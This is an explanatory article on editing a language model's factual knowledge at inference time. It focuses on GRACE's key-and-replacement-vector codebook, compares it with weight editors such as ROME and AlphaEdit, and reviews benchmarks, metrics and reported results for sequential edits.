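# Editing a language model's knowledge by replacing hidden states at inference time: sequential edits and rephrased questions

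## Knowledge edits and how their success is measured

Knowledge editing corrects individual answers of a language model without retraining it. Some answers become outdated after training ends, and others were wrong from the start. Retraining would fix both, but it is far too expensive a way to correct one answer. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the cost of training the first LLaMA model at more than 2.4 million dollars.

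An edit is a single correction, consisting of a prompt and the new answer the model should give, called the edit target. Some editors (the programs that make edits) change the model's parameters, which is called weight editing. Others leave the parameters unchanged and keep the edits in a store beside the model. For example, GRACE, built by Hartvigsen and colleagues, swaps a stored vector into the model's computation when a question resembles one in its store. In practice, both kinds of editor need to handle lifelong editing, which means hundreds or thousands of edits made one after another on the same deployed model.

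Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, print a typical example. The prompt is "Which continent is Berkner Island in?" and the edit target is "South America". With it come a rephrasing, "On which continent is Berkner Island located?", and an unrelated question about who gets the golden boot, football's prize for the top scorer, in a tie. After a correct edit the model answers "South America" to both island questions. On the golden boot nothing changes: whatever the model answered before, right or wrong, it should answer still. (Berkner Island actually lies off Antarctica. False targets are common in test sets, and they do little harm there, because the test is whether the new answer takes hold.)

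An edit's scope is the set of queries whose answers it should change. The rephrased island question is in scope, and the golden boot question is not. Harder cases include "Which continent is Greenland in?", which has nearly the same wording as the edit prompt but should keep its old answer.

### Where an answer comes from

Practically all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors in turn. A token's hidden state is the vector the model computes for it at a given layer. LLaMA-3-8B, which many editing experiments use, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

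Each layer does two things. An attention step lets a token's hidden state draw on the hidden states of other tokens. Then a feed-forward block transforms each hidden state on its own, using two matrices with a nonlinear function σ between them. Leaving out constant terms, and some details that vary between models, the block computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h).$$

The first matrix and σ turn the incoming vector *h* into a longer vector of activations, *a* = σ(*W*₁*h*), with 14,336 entries in LLaMA-3-8B. The second matrix turns *a* back into a vector of the original size, which the layer adds to the hidden state. Weight editors mostly change *W*₂, which their designers treat as a kind of lookup table that takes a pattern of activations for "Berkner Island" and returns information about Berkner Island.

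The model generates its answer one token at a time. To choose the next token, it converts the latest token's top-layer hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The first token of an answer therefore depends on the hidden state of the last prompt token, and changing that vector at some layer can be enough to change the answer.

All this describes decoder-only models, such as the LLaMA and Qwen families, in which one stack of layers both processes the prompt and generates the answer. A token's hidden state in these models depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last prompt token's hidden state can reflect the whole question. Hartvigsen and colleagues ran their question-answering tests on T5, an encoder-decoder model. Its encoder processes the question, and each token's hidden state there depends on the words to both its left and its right. A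 separate stack, the decoder, generates the answer using the encoder's output. Results on T5 may not carry over to a decoder-only model, because the hidden states available to an editor contain different information.

### Reliability, generalisation and locality

Suppose an editor makes *T* edits in sequence. Edit *t* has a prompt *xₜ*, a rephrasing *x′ₜ*, an edit target *yₜ* and an unrelated query *uₜ*. Write *f*₀ for the model before any edit and *f_T* for the model after the last one. The three standard scores, in the form that Wang and colleagues give them, are

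$$\text{Reliability} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[f_T(x_t)=y_t]$$

$$\text{Generalisation} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[f_T(x'_t)=y_t]$$

$$\text{Locality} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}[f_T(u_t)=f_0(u_t)]$$

where **1**[·] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Every term uses the final model. An edit that worked at first and that a later edit then destroyed counts as a failure.

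Suppose a model is tested after ten sequential edits. It gives the edit target for nine of the ten edit prompts, so reliability is 0.9. It gives the target for four of the ten rephrasings, so generalisation is 0.4. It answers eight of the ten unrelated queries as it did before editing, so locality is 0.8. Some of those eight answers may be wrong, because locality measures only whether answers change, not whether they are correct. An editor that does nothing therefore has perfect locality, which is one reason to read that score alongside the other two.

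Wang and colleagues summarise the three scores with the ordinary mean, which is 0.70 here. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) uses the geometric mean, the cube root of the product, which gives 0.66. The two means differ more when one score is very low. If none of the rephrasings had worked, the ordinary mean would still be 0.57, but the geometric mean would be zero.

Researchers also differ on what counts as a correct answer. The formulas above require the whole edit target. Fang and colleagues count the share of matching tokens, so "South Africa" in place of "South America" scores one half if each word is one token. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) uses a looser criterion and counts an edit as successful if the model gives the edit target a higher probability than the old answer. With two candidates, a model whose output has become noise would still score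 about 50%.

### Three sets of test questions

ZsRE is a set of factual questions with short answers, each with a rephrasing made by translating the question into another language and back. Wang and colleagues take the locality questions from a different dataset, Natural Questions, which contains queries people typed into Google, so these questions seldom relate to the edit.

CounterFact pairs true statements with deliberately false edit targets, such as a different city as the capital of France. Its locality questions keep the relation but replace the subject with a closely related one, which makes it easier to detect an edit that also changes facts about other subjects.

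*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduced WikiBigEdit, a dataset of 506,035 question-answer pairs built from changes to the public database Wikidata between February and July 2024. To test locality, it matches each edit with a fact that has a similar subject and relation but a different answer.

### Why repeated weight edits interfere

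ROME, a weight editor from 2022, shows the problem in its simplest form. To install an edit, ROME picks one feed-forward block, takes the activation vector *a* that the subject produces there, and works out the output *v* that would lead the model to the edit target. It then changes *W*₂ so that *a* yields *v*. In the simplified form that Suresh and Hariharan give, the new matrix is

$$W_2' = W_2 + \frac{(v - W_2 a)\,a^{\top}}{a^{\top}a}.$$

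After the edit, the output for *a* is exactly *v*. The output for another subject's activation vector *b* also shifts, by (*v* − *W*₂*a*) times *aᵀb*/*aᵀa*, unless *b* is orthogonal to *a*. If *a* and *b* have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.1, the output for *b* shifts by a tenth of the correction made for *a*.

One such shift probably does no visible harm. A thousand of them add up to about three full corrections if they point in random directions, and to a hundred if they all point the same way. *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing* (2026) provides some evidence that edits can point the same way. It studied models that take images as well as text, and found that later edits repeatedly changed the same small set of parameters, mostly in the same direction, so that earlier edits gradually disappeared.

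Wang and colleagues measured how ROME performed as edits accumulated in LLaMA-2-7B, using ZsRE questions. Reliability was 0.85 after one edit, 0.64 after ten, 0.23 after a hundred and 0.01 after a thousand. Locality fell from 0.99 after one edit to 0.00 after a thousand. The unedited model had scored 0.36 on the edit questions, far better than the model with a thousand edits.

The damage comes more from applying edits one after another than from the number of edits. MEMIT, a successor to ROME, can compute many edits together. In the same experiments, its reliability was 0.04 after 1,000 sequential edits, while its batch version reached 0.69.

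### AlphaEdit and the limits of protection

AlphaEdit, from 2024, is a more serious attempt to stop the interference. It collects activation vectors from ordinary text (100,000 Wikipedia samples in the runs by Fang and colleagues) and finds directions in which these vectors have almost no component. A projection matrix *P* then confines every update Δ to those directions. For a collected vector *a*₀, *Pa*₀ = 0, so (*W*₂ + Δ*P*)*a*₀ = *W*₂*a*₀ and the output does not change, however large the update is.

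Fang and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-3.1-8B with ZsRE questions. The overall score is the geometric mean.

| Edits | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Overall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| 5,000 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

For the first 2,000 edits on ZsRE, AlphaEdit does far better than ROME. Its locality falls throughout, though, and all its scores collapse somewhere before 5,000 edits. ZsRE is also the easier test. On WikiBigEdit, where the locality questions are much more closely related to the edits, AlphaEdit's locality fell to 0.19 after 1,000 edits.

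Fang and colleagues blame the projection matrix, which cannot protect directions that later edits add because AlphaEdit computes it only once. AlphaEdit also penalises updates that disturb earlier edits, but a penalty is weaker than a projection. This would explain lost edits well, but it seems a less natural explanation for the early loss of locality, because the unrelated questions in ZsRE concern things the model learned in pretraining. A likelier cause of that loss is that the projection is computed from a finite sample, so it only approximates the directions that need protecting. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the resulting leak accumulates over a sequence of edits.

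Suresh and Hariharan ran AlphaEdit on CounterFact in batches of 100 edits and found that performance broke down at roughly the same point. Results were stable up to 3,000 edits. On Llama3-8B, the share of successful edits was 99% after 2,000 edits, 49% after 5,000 and 69% after 10,000. Their criterion compares two candidate answers, so guessing would also score about 49%, and that figure does not mean that half the edits survived. The partial recovery is odd, and on GPT-J, an older model, it was nearly complete, at 98%. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation.

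Llama3-8B's general abilities did not recover. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 by 10,000 edits. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) tracked the edited weight matrix during a similar run and found that its dominant directions rotated steadily away from their starting positions as general ability declined.

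### Do the weights have to decay?

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives worst-case bounds on how large an edited matrix can grow. For editors like ROME and MEMIT, which ignore earlier edits, the bound rises in proportion to the number of edits. For editors like AlphaEdit, which take earlier edits into account, it rises with the logarithm of that number. The paper also introduces an editor whose bound stays constant. This editor keeps running totals over all edits so far and, at each new edit, uses them to compute the matrix that would result from applying all the edits jointly to the original weights. The memory needed for the totals does not grow with the number of edits.

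On Qwen3-8B with CounterFact questions, this editor's success rate was 98.8% after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Generalisation was much weaker, at 49% after 10,000 edits. MMLU accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.5% to 70.5%.

The locality scores are low throughout, falling from 11.3% to 8.8% over that range, and from about 38% to 37% on ZsRE. They are hard to interpret because Suresh and Hariharan report a ZsRE locality score of only 32% for an unedited Llama3-8B, which is impossible if the score compares the model with its original version. The scores may partly reflect how often the model matches a reference answer, which would make them a weaker measure of damage from editing.

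Weight editing does not always collapse, so the case for keeping edits outside the weights rests on side effects. A weight edit alters a matrix that every query passes through, and the editor can only try to limit the effect on other queries. In tests by Fang and colleagues, UltraEdit, another recent weight editor, kept its reliability at 0.86 through 10,000 edits, but its locality fell to 0.42. With frozen weights and an external store, a query that matches no stored edit gets exactly the same computation as before the first edit. On LLaMA-2-7B, after the same 1,000 ZsRE edits on which ROME failed, Wang and colleagues measured a reliability of 0.93 and a locality of 1.00 for GRACE, but a generalisation of only 0.08.

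## Storing one edit as a key and a replacement vector

GRACE leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores each edit as one entry in a codebook attached to a single layer. The entry contains a key, a replacement vector and a deferral radius. The key is the model's hidden state for the edit prompt, and the replacement vector makes the model produce the edit target. The deferral radius sets how close a later question's hidden state must be to the key for the edit to apply.

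### Making the edit

Suppose the first edit is for the Berkner Island question, with "South America" as the edit target. The user chooses one layer for all edits. GRACE runs the question through the model and copies the vector that enters this layer at the last prompt token. This copy is the key, *k*, which needs no training.

The replacement vector does need training, because nobody can tell in advance which vector will lead the remaining layers to "South America". GRACE starts with a vector *v* of random numbers, puts it in place of the layer's output at the last prompt token, and lets the rest of the model run as usual. The loss measures how improbable the edit target still is:

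$$L(v) = -\sum_{j}\log P(y_j \mid x,\, y_{<j},\, v)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *yⱼ* is the *j*-th token of the edit target, and *y*₍<ⱼ₎ is the target tokens before it. Backpropagation computes how each number in *v* affects the loss, and an optimiser then adjusts only *v*. Hartvigsen and colleagues run 100 of these steps, but stop early on short-answer tasks once the output is correct. Their learning rate is 1.0, a hundred times the rate that worked best for ordinary fine-tuning in the same experiments. They needed such large steps because the editor can change the output only through a single vector at a single layer.

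Finally, GRACE gives the new entry a preset radius. In the main experiments, this was 0.5 for ZsRE questions and 1.0 for the other two tasks. A larger radius covers more rephrasings, but also more questions whose answers should not change. Later edits near this entry can enlarge or shrink its radius.

Training the replacement vector can fail. Fang and colleagues built HoReN, an editor with the same basic design as GRACE, and compared the two at the same layer of SEA-LION, a 32-billion-parameter model. After 100 edits, GRACE's reliability was 0.46 and HoReN's was 1.00. Repeating an edit prompt reproduces its key exactly, so GRACE should have found the right entries. Training probably failed to make many of its replacement vectors produce the target answers. The tests used GRACE's original settings on every model, and a different learning rate might have helped.

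### Answering a query

After the edit, every question passes through the lower layers as before. At the chosen layer, GRACE takes the incoming vector for the last prompt token, *q*, and finds the nearest key, *k*ᵢ. The layer's output at that token is then

$$h = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \lVert q-k_i\rVert < \varepsilon_i\\[2pt] f(q) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where *v*ᵢ and *ε*ᵢ are the replacement vector and radius stored with that key, *f* is the original layer, and ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance.

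Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector has two numbers, the key is (2.0, 1.0) and the radius is 0.5. A rephrasing at (2.3, 1.2) is 0.36 away from the key, so it gets the replacement vector. Another at (2.5, 1.4) is 0.64 away, so it gets the unedited model's answer. The golden boot question should be much further from the key, so it should also get its old answer.

A query within the nearest key's radius gets the same replacement vector as the edit prompt, regardless of its distance from the key. Only the nearest key is considered. If that key is 0.6 away and has a radius of 0.5, the original layer runs, even if a second key 0.9 away has a radius of 1.0.

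### Which layer

Hartvigsen and colleagues describe GRACE as wrapping a layer, but in their experiments it wraps a single matrix inside a feed-forward block. In T5 and BERT this is the second matrix, *W*₂. The key is the activation vector *a* that enters *W*₂, and the replacement vector takes the place of *W*₂*a*. The model still adds the replacement vector to the token's hidden state, so the information that lower layers computed about the question still reaches the higher layers. Replacing the output of a whole layer would erase that information at the last prompt token.

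The choice of layer is a compromise, because the same layer has to recognise questions and change answers. Recognition works best where different wordings of a question produce similar vectors. In T5, Hartvigsen and colleagues found that encoder blocks 2 and 4 generalised to rephrasings better than blocks 0 and 6, which also needed more keys. Changing the answer requires enough layers above the edit to turn the new vector into words. In GPT2-XL they edited the thirty-sixth of 48 layers, because success became less consistent further up. For the main T5 results, they report editing block 7 in one appendix and block 4 in another, which makes the results harder to reproduce because they also found block 7 much harder to edit.

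Fang and colleagues placed the codebook late in every model. In the LLaMA-3 models they chose layer 29, counting from zero, which leaves two layers after it.

### How one vector affects several words

The model generates "South" from the last prompt token, whose hidden state now includes the replacement vector. It generates "America" from the hidden state of "South", which GRACE has not edited directly. In the layers above the edit, however, attention carries information from the replacement vector at the last prompt token to "South". *SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule to trace influence through a model: a component can affect only higher layers, at its own token or at later ones.

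The loss covers the whole edit target, so gradient descent tunes *v* for the later words as well as the first. Language models normally cache what attention uses from earlier tokens, so a single replacement made while the model processes the prompt affects the whole answer.

A replacement in the top feed-forward block of a decoder-only model could directly change only the first word, because no attention step follows it. The model would then have to generate "America" after "South" without help from the edit. T5 avoids this problem because its decoder attends to the encoder's output for every word it generates, so even a change in the last encoder layer can affect the whole answer.

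### Which token

In a decoder-only model, the last prompt token is the natural source for the key because only its hidden state can reflect the whole question. It is also a reasonable place to make the change. *SCAN* traced which internal features contributed to the original answers for 1,000 CounterFact prompts in Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B. About half of the selected features were at the last prompt token, and more than three quarters were at either that token or the last token of the subject.

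Replacing the vector at every token gives the editor more control. Hartvigsen and colleagues consider this reasonable for classification, where the model only has to output a label. For question answering, they compared it with replacing only the last token's vector. In T5's block 2, both methods corrected about as many answers, but replacing only the last token's vector better preserved the model's accuracy on its original task. In block 7, replacing every vector preserved that accuracy better, but too few edits succeeded under any setting for the comparison to mean much.

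The key and the replacement can also use different tokens. For most models, HoReN makes its key by averaging the vectors of the last 60% of prompt tokens, but it changes the output only at the last prompt token.

### Replacing the output or adding to it

HoReN adds its stored vector to the layer's output, whereas GRACE replaces that output with its own stored vector. For the edit prompt itself, either method can produce any result the other can, because adding *δ* = *v* − *o* to the original output *o* has the same effect as replacing *o* with *v*.

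The two differ on rephrasings. Let *o*′ be the original output for a rephrased question that falls within the entry's scope. GRACE again produces *v*. Adding produces

$$o' + \delta = v + (o'-o),$$

which keeps the difference between the two questions. If *v* works only within a narrow range, that difference could spoil the answer. It could also be useful, for instance if the rephrasing asks for a full sentence and the edit prompt asked for a name. Fang and colleagues did not test this choice on its own. Their ablations vary how HoReN matches queries with keys, and whether an entry holds a vector or a small trained module, but none compares adding with replacing. HoReN's better scores are therefore not evidence that adding beats replacing.

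### How this relates to weight editing

Weight editors also change hidden states, though less directly. If an editor adds Δ*W* to the second feed-forward matrix, the block's output becomes

$$(W_2+\Delta W)\,a = W_2a + \Delta W\,a.$$

Liu and colleagues point out in *SCAN* that adding Δ*W* to the weights is the same as leaving them unchanged and adding Δ*W a* to the hidden state. The model adds this term for every token of every input, even when the text is unrelated to the edit.

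ROME's correction varies continuously with the activation vector. In the method's simplified form, another activation vector *b* receives a fraction *aᵀb*/*aᵀa* of the correction made for the edited subject's vector *a*. The full method also adjusts this fraction using activation statistics from ordinary text. GRACE instead shifts the output by *v* − *W*₂*b* within the deferral radius and by exactly zero outside it, so its edits can accumulate without a thousand small shifts adding up. However, a rephrasing just outside the radius gets no correction, whereas ROME would probably still have applied most of it.

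ROME and GRACE edits contain similar information. A single ROME update is the product of two vectors, one the size of an activation vector and one the size of an output. A GRACE entry at the same matrix stores vectors of those same two sizes, plus a radius. ROME sums its products into one matrix, which makes the individual edits hard to recover. GRACE keeps each pair separate, so removing an edit can be as simple as deleting its entry.

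*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes weight changes and added vectors with one formula, in which adding a vector amounts to changing the layer's bias, the constant term in its output. A bias change has the same effect for every input, while the effect of Δ*W* depends on *a*. HoReN's stored vector in effect changes the bias only for matching queries.

They also varied the strength of such interventions in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Stronger interventions moved the output further towards the intended concept but made it less coherent, probably because they pushed hidden states out of the range that later layers normally handle. They did not test GRACE, but its vectors start from random numbers and change in large steps, so it could plausibly have the same problem. Any harm would be confined to queries that trigger an edit.

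The identity is exact for *W*₂ because the matrix's output is added to the hidden state without passing through any nonlinear operation. It is not exact for every weight in the model. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a more general correspondence that holds only to first order, and warns that it may break down when the changes are large.

### How much storage one edit needs

Hartvigsen and colleagues count the numbers in the key and the replacement vector, plus one for the radius:

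$$\text{storage per edit} = |k| + |v| + 1.$$

If both vectors have 4,096 numbers, the size of a hidden state in LLaMA-3-8B, storing an edit takes 4,096 + 4,096 + 1 = 8,193 numbers. Keys are longer when they come from the input to *W*₂, as in the T5 experiments, because activation vectors are longer than hidden states.

| Placement | Key | Replacement vector | Total with radius |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
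| T5, at *W*₂ | 1,024 | 512 | 1,537 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, key the size of a hidden state | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,193 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, at *W*₂ | 14,336 | 4,096 | 18,433 |

At two bytes per number, the two LLaMA entries take about 16 and 37 kilobytes. A thousand edits would need roughly 16 or 37 megabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the model. The formula leaves out the text of the edit target, which GRACE also stores to compare new edits with old ones. For a short answer, this text is only a few tokens.

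Published figures can look smaller because they leave out the keys. Fang and colleagues report 4.10 million stored numbers for 1,000 GRACE edits on LLaMA-3.1-8B, and say that including the keys would roughly double the total. That is right if each key has 4,096 numbers. But they attach the codebook to *W*₂, and keys the size of its input would bring the total to about 18.4 million.

### Earlier designs

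GRACE relies on the idea that a model gives similar hidden states to texts with similar meanings. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, had already put this to use. As they point out, any English speaker knows that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" call for the same continuation, even without knowing what it is. Their system goes through a text collection and stores a key for every position, with the next word as its value. To predict a word, it retrieves the nearest keys (1,024 of them in the main experiments), gives closer ones more weight, and turns their stored words into a probability distribution *p*ₙₙ. It then mixes this with the model's own distribution:

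$$p = \lambda\,p_{\text{NN}} + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}.$$

On Wikipedia text, adding the store cut perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts each word, from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training. On the validation set, keys from the final layer's output lowered perplexity from 17.96 to 17.07, while keys from the normalised input to that layer's feed-forward block lowered it to 16.06. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that attention contributes more to representing the text, and the feed-forward block more to predicting the next word. They did not test keys from inside the block, the source of GRACE's keys for T5.

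Their system has no deferral radius, so the store influences every prediction. It always retrieves the nearest keys, however far away they are, so only the order of the distances needs to be roughly right. GRACE also requires the hidden state of a rephrased question to fall within a fixed distance of the key.

The closest precursor to GRACE's codebook is an image classification method from *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck* (Träuble, Goyal and colleagues, 2022). The method passes an image through a frozen encoder and splits the result into several smaller vectors. Each vector goes to its own codebook, which finds the nearest key by straight-line distance and returns the paired value. A decoder then predicts the class from these values. The keys are fixed before the main training begins, and each training example changes only the values it retrieves, so learning a new class preserves most of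 what the model learned earlier. Every image goes through the codebooks, whereas GRACE adds keys only when someone corrects an error and uses the original model for everything else.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, worked on sequential edits at about the same time as GRACE's designers. They add one neuron to the last feed-forward block for each mistake. With *q* now standing for the input to that block, the patched output is

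$$\mathrm{FFN}'(q) = \mathrm{FFN}(q) + \sigma(q\cdot k_p + b_p)\,v_p.$$

The neuron's key *kₚ*, threshold *bₚ* and output vector *vₚ* all need training. With a ReLU activation function, the patch contributes nothing when *q*·*kₚ* + *bₚ* is below zero, and above zero its contribution grows linearly with that sum. The patch therefore has a cutoff, as GRACE does, and a graded effect, as ROME does.

Huang and colleagues chose the last block so that no later component could cancel the correction. The drawback is that each patch fixes only one token, so an answer with three wrong tokens needs three patches. They also have to save queries from earlier examples and train each new patch to stay inactive on them. GRACE needs no such examples, because it copies its key from the edit prompt and treats other questions as the same if they fall within a preset radius of that key.

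## Adding thousands of edits without disturbing earlier ones

When the codebook has many entries, two keys can lie so close together that their preset radii overlap. GRACE therefore sets how far each edit reaches whenever a new edit arrives, using the distance *d* between the new prompt's vector and the nearest stored key.

### Add, expand or split

Let *ε* be the nearest key's radius and *ε*₀ the initial radius of a new entry. The procedure that Hartvigsen and colleagues give has three cases:

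- If the codebook is empty or *d* > *ε* + *ε*₀, the radii would not overlap, and GRACE adds an entry with radius *ε*₀.
- If they would overlap and both edits have the same target, GRACE expands the existing radius to cover the new prompt and adds no key.
- If they would overlap and the targets differ, GRACE splits the space. It adds an entry and sets both radii to *d*/2.

Suppose the vectors are points on a line and the initial radius is 3. Edit A is added first, with its key at 0. Edit B has a different answer and a key at 4. The distance between the keys is less than 3 + 3, so GRACE sets both radii to 2. Edit C is then added with a third answer and a key at 1. The nearest key is A's, at a distance of 1, so GRACE sets the radii of A and C to 0.5. B keeps its radius because GRACE adjusts only the nearest entry.

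| | Radius of A (key at 0) | Radius of B (key at 4) | Radius of C (key at 1) |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| After edit A | 3 | – | – |
| After edit B | 2 | 2 | – |
| After edit C | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

All three edit prompts still produce their target answers, since each is at distance zero from its own key. But a rephrasing of A at −1, which produced A's answer before C was added, now produces the unedited model's answer, even though C is on the other side of A.

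GRACE uses only the nearest key, so it would match a question at 0.4 with A and one at 0.6 with C even if both radii were larger. Shrinking the radii isn't needed to separate A and C, and only makes the unedited model answer more questions. This caution makes some sense, because a conflict shows that questions with different answers lie close together in that region.

The same formula can also widen a radius. If a fourth edit with yet another answer is at −3, it is 3 away from A, which is less than 0.5 + 3, so the split raises A's radius from 0.5 to 1.5.

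The paper's text and pseudocode give different rules for expanding a radius. Suppose a rephrasing of A, with A's answer, had arrived at −2.5 after B but before C. In the text, GRACE enlarges A's radius just enough to include the new prompt, from 2 to about 2.5. In the pseudocode, GRACE adds the initial radius, which brings A's radius to 5. The pseudocode's rule enlarges a radius by the same amount every time, however close the new prompt is, so the radius could soon take in many unrelated questions. Fang and colleagues list "coverage-based" expansion among GRACE's default settings, which fits the text, so the error is probably in the pseudocode.

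### Why earlier edits survive

Each entry has its own replacement vector, and training a new one leaves the others unchanged. The keys also remain valid because they come from the layers below the codebook, which never change. An edit prompt therefore produces the same vector after ten thousand edits as it did at the start. This would not hold if GRACE edited several layers, because a replacement in a lower layer would change the vectors that reach a codebook further up.

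The effect is clear in Fang and colleagues' comparison of GRACE with WISE, which also leaves the original weights unchanged but trains its edits into a single shared copy of one weight matrix. The table gives reliability on ZsRE questions.

| Model | GRACE, 2,000 edits | GRACE, 10,000 edits | WISE, 2,000 edits | WISE, 10,000 edits |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
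| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| SEA-LION-32B | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

GRACE's reliability changes little on any model as edits accumulate. The accumulation doesn't explain its low scores on the two largest models, since its score on SEA-LION was about as low after the first 100 edits.

Earlier edits are less safe when an editor moves its stored keys. MELO, a related editor, groups edits into clusters and moves each cluster's centre, which serves as its key, as new edits join. Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, varied how often these centres moved while MELO edited a classifier of court documents. With more updates, MELO more often retrieved a different module from the one it had trained for an edit, and accuracy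 fell on both edited and unedited documents. MELO also retrains its modules alongside these updates, which may explain some of the drop.

### How an edit can still be lost

Expanding an entry's radius saves space, but it leaves the merged edit without a key of its own. Once GRACE has merged the rephrasing of A at −2.5 into A's entry, that edit works only while A's radius covers it. When adding C shrinks the radius to 0.5, the model goes back to its old answer for a prompt that somebody had explicitly corrected.

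A second correction to the same question causes a different problem. Suppose an operator edits the name of a country's prime minister, and a year later there is a new one. The two edits have the same prompt but different targets, so *d* is zero and the split gives both entries a radius of zero. No distance is less than zero, so neither entry applies, and the model gives its original answer, which is now two prime ministers out of date. An operator can avoid this by deleting the old entry before adding the new one.

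Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, counted such losses for the lookup scheme that GRACE and MELO share. After 50 edits, the codebook had 269 entries, and the scheme had forgotten 24 keys. After 300 edits, the codebook had 1,554 entries, and the scheme had forgotten 301 keys and had reduced 268 radii because of conflicts. As the codebook grew, the forgotten keys rose from 9% to 19% of the number of entries.

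This seems to contradict GRACE's near-perfect reliability in the tests by Fang and colleagues, but those tests used only one wording per edit. GRACE recognised at most 6% of rephrasings in them, which suggests that most entries covered little beyond their own prompt. Entries that small seldom overlap, but Rizwan and colleagues stored several paraphrases of each edit, which makes overlaps much more likely.

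When a new edit conflicts with an earlier one, HoReN adds a new entry and leaves the old one unchanged. If the two edits have the same target, it keeps the existing key and trains the stored vector further on the new wording. Its reliability stayed above 0.99 through 50,000 ZsRE edits on LLaMA-3.1-8B, but locality fell from 1.00 to 0.89, probably because unrelated questions landed near a stored key more often as the number of keys grew. Editing the same question again with a different answer is still awkward, since it creates two identical keys with different answers. Fang and colleagues leave edits that conflict over time to future work.

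### GRACE's original experiments

Hartvigsen and colleagues tested GRACE on three tasks, using models that were small even at the time. They corrected actual mistakes the models had made, whereas many earlier studies used invented edits.

The first model was a T5 with 60 million parameters, trained to answer questions from Natural Questions. Its 1,000 edits came from 200 ZsRE questions, each in five wordings. The second was a BERT model that sorted US Supreme Court documents by topic. It was trained on cases decided between 1946 and 1982, and its edits came from cases between 1991 and 2009, after the rules for assigning topics had changed. GRACE made an edit only when the model misclassified an incoming document, which happened for 381 of the 931 documents.

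The third task used 238 short biographies that GPT-3 had written in the style of Wikipedia. Annotators had marked the false sentences, and each edit trained GPT2-XL to produce the real Wikipedia sentence instead. GPT2-XL's score is perplexity (lower is better), T5's is F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, and BERT's is accuracy.

| | T5, ZsRE questions | BERT, court documents | GPT2-XL, biographies |
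|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Edits | 1,000 | 381 | 1,392 |
| Keys | 137 | 252 | 1,341 |
| Editing data, unedited model | 0.31 | 0.55 | 132.7 |
| Edit retention, after all edits | 0.96 | 0.82 | 7.14 |
| Original test data, unedited model | 0.72 | 0.99 | 15.98 |
| Test retention, after all edits | 0.69 | 0.81 | 15.84 |

Other methods could match this result on the edits or on the model's original data, but not on both. Ordinary fine-tuning of T5 scored 0.82 on the edits, but its score on the original test data fell to 0.56. Retraining periodically on all past edits scored 0.99 on the edits and 0.27 on the test data. On the biographies, ROME ended with a perplexity of 103.82 on the edits, not much better than the unedited model, and 30.28 on ordinary web text.

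The BERT result is the weakest, with accuracy on the original test data falling from 0.99 to 0.81. No weight had changed, so the whole loss must come from misfires, where an entry captures a query it shouldn't and replaces the hidden state.

All five wordings of each question were used as edits, so T5's edit retention of 0.96 does not measure generalisation. Luo and colleagues reprint the T5 scores with the labels swapped, giving GRACE 0.69 on edits and 0.96 on the original test data, although the unedited model scored only 0.72 on that data.

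### How many entries a codebook needs

GRACE used one key for every 7.3 edits to T5, on average. Since each question had only five wordings, some keys must have covered more than one question. All five wordings of "In what war did Carlos W. Colby fight?" shared a key whose answer was "American Civil War", and a similar question about another soldier could have shared that key.

A codebook needs at least one key for each distinct answer. In the biographies, every target was a different sentence, and GRACE used almost as many keys as there were edits. For court documents, the number of keys falls between one per answer and one per edit. The eleven topics would in principle need only eleven keys, but long documents on the same topic can have very different hidden states.

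Rizwan and colleagues report much larger codebooks. In their tests, GRACE needed 658 entries for 1,000 ZsRE edits and 1,682 for 300 CounterFact edits. The CounterFact figure is more than five entries per edit, even though GRACE adds at most one key at a time. They probably counted each fact as one edit but also stored its paraphrases, which they say GRACE needs in order to generalise. For each edit, their CounterFact training data contained the edit prompt, one paraphrase from the dataset and three more written by ChatGPT. Five prompts per edit gives 1,500 for 300 edits, which accounts for most of the 1,682 entries.

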